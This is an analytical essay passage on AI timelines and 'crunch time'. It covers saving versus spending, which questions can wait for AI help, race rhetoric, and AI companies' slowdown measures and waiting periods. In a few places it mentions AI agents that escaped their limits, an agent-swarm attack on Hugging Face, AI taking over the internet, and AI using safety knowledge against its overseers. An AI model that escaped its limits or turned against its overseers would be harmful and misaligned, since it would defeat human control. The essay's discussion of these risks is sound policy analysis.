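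If a fund grows at a rate *g* and has a chance *h* each year of becoming useless, waiting a year multiplies the amount a donor can expect to use by (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*). Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives two forecasts that could stand in for *h*. Ord saw about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, or 4.4% a year. He defines this roughly as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with people's and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo's forecast of an AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks implied a 28% chance before the American presidential term ends in January 2029, or about 11% a year.

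If such AI makes savings useless and the fund grows by 5% a year, a donor who accepts Ord's figure breaks even by waiting, while one who accepts Kokotajlo's figure loses nearly 7% a year. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the resources of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, have historically grown faster, by 10–25% a year. At 25%, a donor gains by waiting even on Kokotajlo's figure. But much of that growth came from recruiting people and donors, which takes money and work, so a donor who just leaves a fund in the bank wouldn't get it.

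Even a fund that survives until crunch time could be hard to use. If AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money, because there won't be time to train enough researchers to use tens of billions of dollars well. That lowers *m* for donors but not for people who already have the skills.

AI workers might solve this problem. Once an AI can do a safety researcher's job, a donor could hire thousands of copies without interviewing anyone. But the copies would need chips that AI companies would also want for their own research. A donor who plans to buy help during an intelligence explosion should probably arrange the computing power beforehand.

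Political influence is harder to save than money. A small group that advises a government when few others are interested may have to compete with large companies a few years later. When several donors share the same aims, each may hold back in the hope that the others will pay first, a problem that one large donor doesn't have.

AI companies can save time in a similar way. If the leader slows down, it uses up part of its lead, and *Slowing AI* points out that it can't use the same part again later. Laws work differently, because a government that has slowed AI down once will probably find it easier to do so again. But a temporary ban on only the largest training runs would let smaller companies catch up and leave the leader with less time to spare when the danger is greatest.

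### Does expertise add to AI research or multiply it?

If AI will soon do most of the research on AI safety, the work people do now may hardly matter. A forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, shows that this depends on how human and machine research combine.

Suppose people contribute 1 unit of research and AI will contribute 100. In the additive model, doubling the human contribution raises the total from 101 to 102, a gain of about 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so doubling their understanding of the subject doubles the total.

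The multiplicative model also favors saving less. Suppose the good done by saved effort is multiplied by √(*x*/50), where *x* is the effort spent now out of a total of 100. The multiplier is 1 if people spend half their effort on learning, and lower if they spend less. With a 50% chance of a crunch time in which effort counts fourfold, the best amount to spend now rises from 20 to about 61. Someone who saved everything would reach crunch time with no expertise, and the saved effort would do no good.

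One commenter replied that human supervision won't be the bottleneck for long. The commenter argued that companies will hold back their best AI because they can't be sure it is safe, so people should work on oversight methods that let companies use stronger AI without raising the chance of a catastrophe. This would help with every research problem, while expertise in one problem helps mainly with that one. The post's author objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe scientifically, so nobody can know whether a method raises it.

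That objection goes too far. A safety team can judge one plan less worrying than another without putting a number on either. But the team needs expertise to make that judgment, so work on oversight doesn't remove the need for people who understand the research.

Another commenter found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves, because otherwise they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI still mainly speeds up research by assisting people. So for now AI probably multiplies people's work more than it adds to it, though that may later reverse.

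Research could be useful even if people never finish it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research programme to a capable AI, and that without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument holds even if AI is certain to arrive soon, but it requires the first people or AI systems to do automated safety research to know about the programme and take it seriously.

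### The costliest time to be safe

Help from AI is useful only if it comes before the worst danger. Keeping AI safe takes time, money and computing power that developers could otherwise use to make it more capable, and the share needed for safety may be highest partway through the takeoff.

The most dangerous period may be when AI is moderately superhuman and the methods for controlling it are still immature. An AI about as clever as a person has limited ways to take over, since it would struggle to build its own base of power or run a secret laboratory with enough chips. A far more advanced AI could be very dangerous, but by then earlier AI might have worked out how to make it safe.

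Uneven automation would make that period worse. Researchers can often use a simple test to measure whether a model has become more capable, but measuring whether it has become more trustworthy is harder. AI could therefore learn to do capability research before safety research, and the need for safety work would then rise faster than the supply.

If this is right, some preparations have to be finished before the middle of the takeoff. These include agreements that commit companies to expensive safety measures, since a company that adopts them on its own may fall behind. But this reasoning depends on takeoff lasting long enough for the stages to be distinct, and on AI systems passing on what they learn about safety and not using it against their overseers.

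### What can wait for better AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't always leave problems other than alignment to later AI. This is a reply to the many people in AI safety who think only alignment is urgent, because the other problems won't matter if superintelligence is hostile, and superintelligence can solve them if it does what people want.

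They agree that some things can wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs without it helps only until the AI arrives. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably come late.

Work on a problem can't wait if the problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it. A group could use AI that is far from superhuman to seize a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because taking over is easier for an AI if powerful people are helping it. Superintelligence couldn't simply restore the balance of power later, since the people who had seized the country would control the superintelligence.

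In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes long before the problem itself. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some preparations are also slow for reasons that greater intelligence wouldn't remove. Treaties take years to negotiate. Heads of governments and companies usually stay in office for years, so people who want someone else in charge during an intelligence explosion have to act well before it starts. The staff of AI companies have unusual power for now because they can refuse to work for a reckless employer, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs.

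The most interesting window for action is the period before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of getting there first and China has a 20% chance. If doubling a country's resources less than doubles their value to it, China is better off with a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources than with a 20% chance of everything. Under the square-root rule from the allocation model, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. The United States also prefers a guaranteed 80% to an 80% chance of everything, by 0.89 to 0.8. Both countries therefore gain by agreeing to share before they know who will win, but the winner no longer has this incentive afterwards.

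The same fact makes the agreement hard to trust, because the winner will want to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very difficult to make such promises credible, though AI might help verify them. If AI can't do that until it is much more capable, the countries may already know by then who is ahead.

They also suggest ways to slow the explosion itself. One is to speed up research on algorithms now. This would start the explosion sooner, but it would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find later, so the fastest part might be slower. The idea is risky because if the improvements people find also make others easier to find, the explosion would start sooner and be just as fast.

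### A filter or a discount?

The 2026 essay *Which questions can't we punt?* argues for postponing more. It defines the early period of the transition as ending a month or two after AI has multiplied the world's current capacity for strategic research by 100. Its rough guess is that this point is five years away, though it could be anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. The essay says people who study AI strategy should concentrate on decisions that someone has to make before then. They should postpone most questions about how to align superintelligence, divide up space, make deals with advanced AI or protect its welfare, unless they have a specific reason to start now.

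A commenter answered with a calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, making present work nearly worthless, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. The expected value of present work is then still about half of what it would be without any chance of AI help. If the chance of help is 90%, it is about a tenth. Because some questions are many times as important as others, the best question to study now may still be one that AI will probably answer later.

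The same calculation can guide a whole field. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to how much people have already done, a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken deserves half as much work as an equally important one that AI won't help with. A question with a 90% chance deserves a tenth as much. Later questions should therefore get less work, but still some.

A defender of the essay accepted the mathematics but thought that chances above 90% were often reasonable. Before the Industrial Revolution, for example, someone could safely have predicted that the world would become much better able to think about space before anyone went to the Moon. The commenter replied that AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, that outsiders might not get access to it, or that people might need time to absorb its conclusions.

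The essay also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about space. It predicts that people will settle who owns distant galaxies only after they have much better advice, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about treaties that diplomats could write within a few years. Both could be right, because people can leave the detailed rules to later AI and still try to prevent an early treaty from giving everything to whoever gets there first.

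It also makes more sense to postpone thinking than building. A commenter gave the example of biological monitoring and defences, which take time to set up however good the advice is. If later stages go quickly, projects with long lead times have to start early.

### Betting on early or late arrival

Some people plan as if AI will arrive very soon, even if they think it probably won't. They argue that early arrival leaves the world less prepared, so each person's work matters more. *Timelines to what?* gives work a relative weight of 3 if AI arrives before 2029, 1 if it arrives between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if it arrives after 2036.

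The table applies these weights to Kokotajlo's forecast and to a rough reading of Ord's, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to 100 years.

| Arrival | Kokotajlo's chance | Share after weighting | Ord's chance (approximate) | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 28% | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| 2029–2036 | 48% | 34% | 35% | 42% |
| After 2036 | 24% | 6% | 55% | 22% |

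The weights matter nearly as much as the forecasts, but they are poorly supported. They come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and *Timelines to what?* warns that they may be totally wrong. The example given with them is more persuasive. A person who would be 40% more effective every year with a master's degree might still reduce risk more by starting work now, because the degree would take up time when work is most valuable.

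In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Mia Taylor object that such weights usually count only how much people can reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The benefit of reducing that risk also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator seizes power instead.

They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they multiply together the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation.

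| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

In both sets of estimates, a future without a takeover is worth most if AI arrives in 2035. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the ranking.) Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case, before accounting for how likely each date is.

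MacAskill and Taylor think that skilled people who can start immediately probably pass this test and should therefore focus on early arrival. Donors probably don't pass, because money takes time to use well, so they should plan for arrival closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on later dates, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

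These recommendations are useful mainly as a list of what to consider. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The low values for 2045 depend heavily on the judgements that China is more likely to lead by then and that a Chinese lead is much more likely to leave fewer than 20 people in control of nearly everything. Both are debatable, and a reader who thinks an American coup is almost as likely would rank the years differently.

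*Broad Timelines* argues that people should plan for the whole range of arrival dates that informed people find credible, rather than choose one. Ord, who wrote it, wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, but thinks that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on it. Wiblin (2026) interviewed him again in August for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and reports that Ord still granted that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but wanted a balanced mix.

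Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so Ord no longer thinks five years is too long. Founding a research field or an organisation can take longer and still be worth it. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

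The 80% depends on Ord's forecast. Kokotajlo's median in the same essay was 2030, so anyone who shared it would expect a book begun in early 2026 to lose more than half its value. Ord also notes that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the chance of being too late. His argument shows that long projects can be worth starting despite a good chance of early arrival, but it doesn't show that most of them are.

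The case for early arrival has strengthened since Ord and Forethought made these estimates, because METR has reported faster progress at Anthropic and several forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier. That should change the plans of people who can choose between doing useful work now and doing it later. It matters less to a student who needs three years of training. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, the student will be too late to contribute as a trained researcher, however likely that date has become, so the value of the training depends mainly on what it would achieve if AI arrives later.

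## What does calling the present crunch time do to people and institutions?

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that nearly all its new effort would go into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It reasoned that AGI might come soon, that laws and norms for it weren't yet settled, and that few people were working on the risks. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and less to build up the effective altruism movement. It accepted that other fields would become more neglected, and called the decision a bet.

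Urgency explains only part of this change. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI. The announcement also has no figures for how many readers changed careers. One critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that people have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at.

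In January 2025, a writer on an effective altruism forum argued that people were probably entering crunch time and that many plans for governing AI had been made obsolete by recent events, including forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner, Trump's return to office, OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's cheap Chinese models. The writer advised people to give much less weight to plans that take several years and to consider jobs at the leading AI companies, since those companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves. A reader replied that openly available models had moved closer to the leading ones, and that researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed to do research. The case for changing jobs therefore depended on a forecast about company secrecy as well as one about AGI.

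Funding seems to have changed less than the way people talk. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that much AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, though forecasts gave a 25–75% chance of it within five to ten years. By his quick estimates, efforts to get safety rules adopted received less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cited a LinkedIn count that found three AI governance researchers for every advocate.

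Dickens himself favours advocacy. His figures cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether any funder has started to spend faster. But they count against the fear that urgency has already left slow AI safety research short of money. That fear is better founded for fields outside AI, where 80,000 Hours itself expects more neglect.

### One diagnosis, several policies

Donald Trump and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both speak as if AI will soon decide a great deal, but they draw opposite conclusions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6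 to 12 months.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two now, if researchers spend it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't think this was true in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. In his view, the models of that time were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Trump refused to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That position follows from Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage, because every month of delay would then help the rival. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also opposed Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

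Amodei accepts part of Trump's reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Others who share his sense of danger want much stronger measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have it resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful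 for people to control.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even an extra year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

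### How much time have the companies gained?

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at every company and let an agency extend it.

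The waiting period is the most interesting of these measures because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds of improvement a year, and a wait of 14 days would allow at most 26. These limits hold only if the rule covers every improvement. Otherwise, a company could make many small changes, none of them large enough to count as a new frontier model.

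Lifland estimated how much delay each length of wait would cause, generously assuming that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

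The six-week training delay does much less. In Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research at the company continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead over its rivals while the world gains almost no time. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model from theft, which was one of the delay's stated purposes.

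It is hard to say how much of this caution comes from a belief in crunch time. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents escaped their limits, and a company might pause after such incidents whatever it believed about the future. Anthropic's delay is a better example of caution based on that belief, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers took his first essay for marketing.

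Altman's change of tone is easier to see. On the day Amodei's first essay came out, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). His 2025 essay, which described a gentle singularity, gave readers little reason to think that 2026 was the year to slow down. The two positions are compatible, though, because smooth progress can still reach a dangerous level.

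Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Holding it back would slow the use of AI but not progress in its capabilities, and outsiders would know less about the most dangerous models.

### Starting a race or stopping one

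People worried about the language of an AI race long before these essays. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) noted that companies and governments increasingly described AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They treated this rhetoric and the race itself as separate dangers, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They therefore looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

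A simple example shows how the story could cause the race. Suppose a company can spend three months on extra safety tests, which it values at 3 units. If its rival races ahead in that time, the company loses 10 units. It should run the tests if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is below 30%. Then a president declares that the winner takes everything, and the company raises its estimate from 20% to 40% and skips the tests. The rival hears the same speech and reasons the same way, so both race, although neither had planned to.

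People who defend talk of crunch time can use the same example. If a shared warning lowers each company's estimate from 40% to 20%, both run the tests. People can also use a warning to tell many others at once that the time for preparing is over, which they can't do by worrying privately. Something like this happened on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman made the same promise within hours. Such evaluators could check whether each company keeps its later promises, which matters because a company gains by announcing a slowdown and secretly racing.

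Not every company has responded to the signal, however. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Companies also sacrifice much less by giving evaluators access than by giving up a lead, so Altman's quick reply doesn't show that they would match one another on steps that require bigger sacrifices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also accelerates the field.

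Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is plausible, and the events of 2026 fit it. But we can't tell from those events how much was due to the words and how much to real competition. An experiment could help. For example, researchers could give officials the same facts about a rival's AI with and without the language of a race.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

A related complaint is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

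Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

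The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
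| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

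This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But a person can rate both dangers highly, while a minister with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The headlines were also about extinction in general, so the experiments don't test the effect of claiming that the decisive moment is now.

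Such warnings may have little effect on the wider public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. They also note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

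The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The message test shows which themes worked but doesn't show that these are the reasons. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations. Also, when people respond well to a message, it doesn't mean they will vote or protest.

The people who respond most strongly may be those who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event on AI risk at Harvard. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Afterwards, 96% agreed, a difference of two or three people. The share who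 agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%, so the event mostly strengthened a view that participants already held.

### When the moment passes

Climate campaigners have more experience with deadlines. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people should do now that the deadline had passed. People might have given up if they took it literally, or ignored the next deadline if they had already heard several.

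In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues criticise the fixed deadlines that became popular after the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported on 1.5°C of warming. They want the panel to take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the credibility of such a deadline. One problem with these deadlines is that action after the date still helps, because each fraction of a degree of warming does more damage. The comparison with AI is weaker if an AI takeover or a lock-in would be irreversible, because action afterwards might then achieve nothing. But nobody knows when such an event would happen, so a campaigner who names a year also risks losing credibility.

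80,000 Hours originally wrote that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Later that year, several leading forecasters moved their dates earlier again.

A missed date should damage a careful forecaster's credibility only slightly. Suppose one group gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and a group of sceptics gives it 5%. If 2030 passes without AGI, the sceptics had given that result 95% and the other group 70%, so the odds that the sceptics are the better forecasters rise by a factor of only about 1.4. But a listener who remembers the 30% as 90% would raise those odds by a factor of 9.5. "Crunch time" has no number attached, so listeners can easily remember it as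 a firm prediction.

A forum user called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours could promise in advance to leave its "emergency AGI response mode" if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models hadn't passed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, but it didn't publish any with the announcement. A public rule would make it harder to extend the emergency year after year, and would show people in other fields that the change could be temporary.

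Such a rule might also limit exhaustion. People can work at an emergency pace for a few months, but few can do it for ten years, and the forecasts allow for either length of time. Some people may burn out before the period when they could do the most good, and those who stay may be worse at questioning the plan. This is conjecture, and testing it would mean following people who expect early arrival and people who expect late arrival for several years, then comparing how many in each group leave the field and how good their work is.

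### Emergency powers

The objection about power has become more concrete now that Amodei has proposed a law that would let government block a model's release, and even its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, replied that Amodei worries about the aims of AI but not about those of the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects that if rules apply only to the biggest companies, those companies will end up writing them and keeping others out.

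The second half of this criticism is a familiar problem with regulation, and Anthropic would clearly have influence over such a law. The first half is a little unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed however good the process is, because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work. No government had used such a power when they wrote, so neither side can point to abuses or successes in AI. Much would depend on whether the power expires or a court can review it.

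Urgent action doesn't require sweeping powers, though. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that rigorous methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop, and that detailed regulation based on poor understanding could do harm. He proposed that companies treat safety commitments like early versions of a product, publishing rough ones, finding their flaws and improving them often.

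This lets people act before they are sure that a critical period has begun, and does little harm if it hasn't. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in early commitments and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. But a company can also revise a commitment by deleting it when it becomes inconvenient, so Dickens wants the law to make published safety policies binding.
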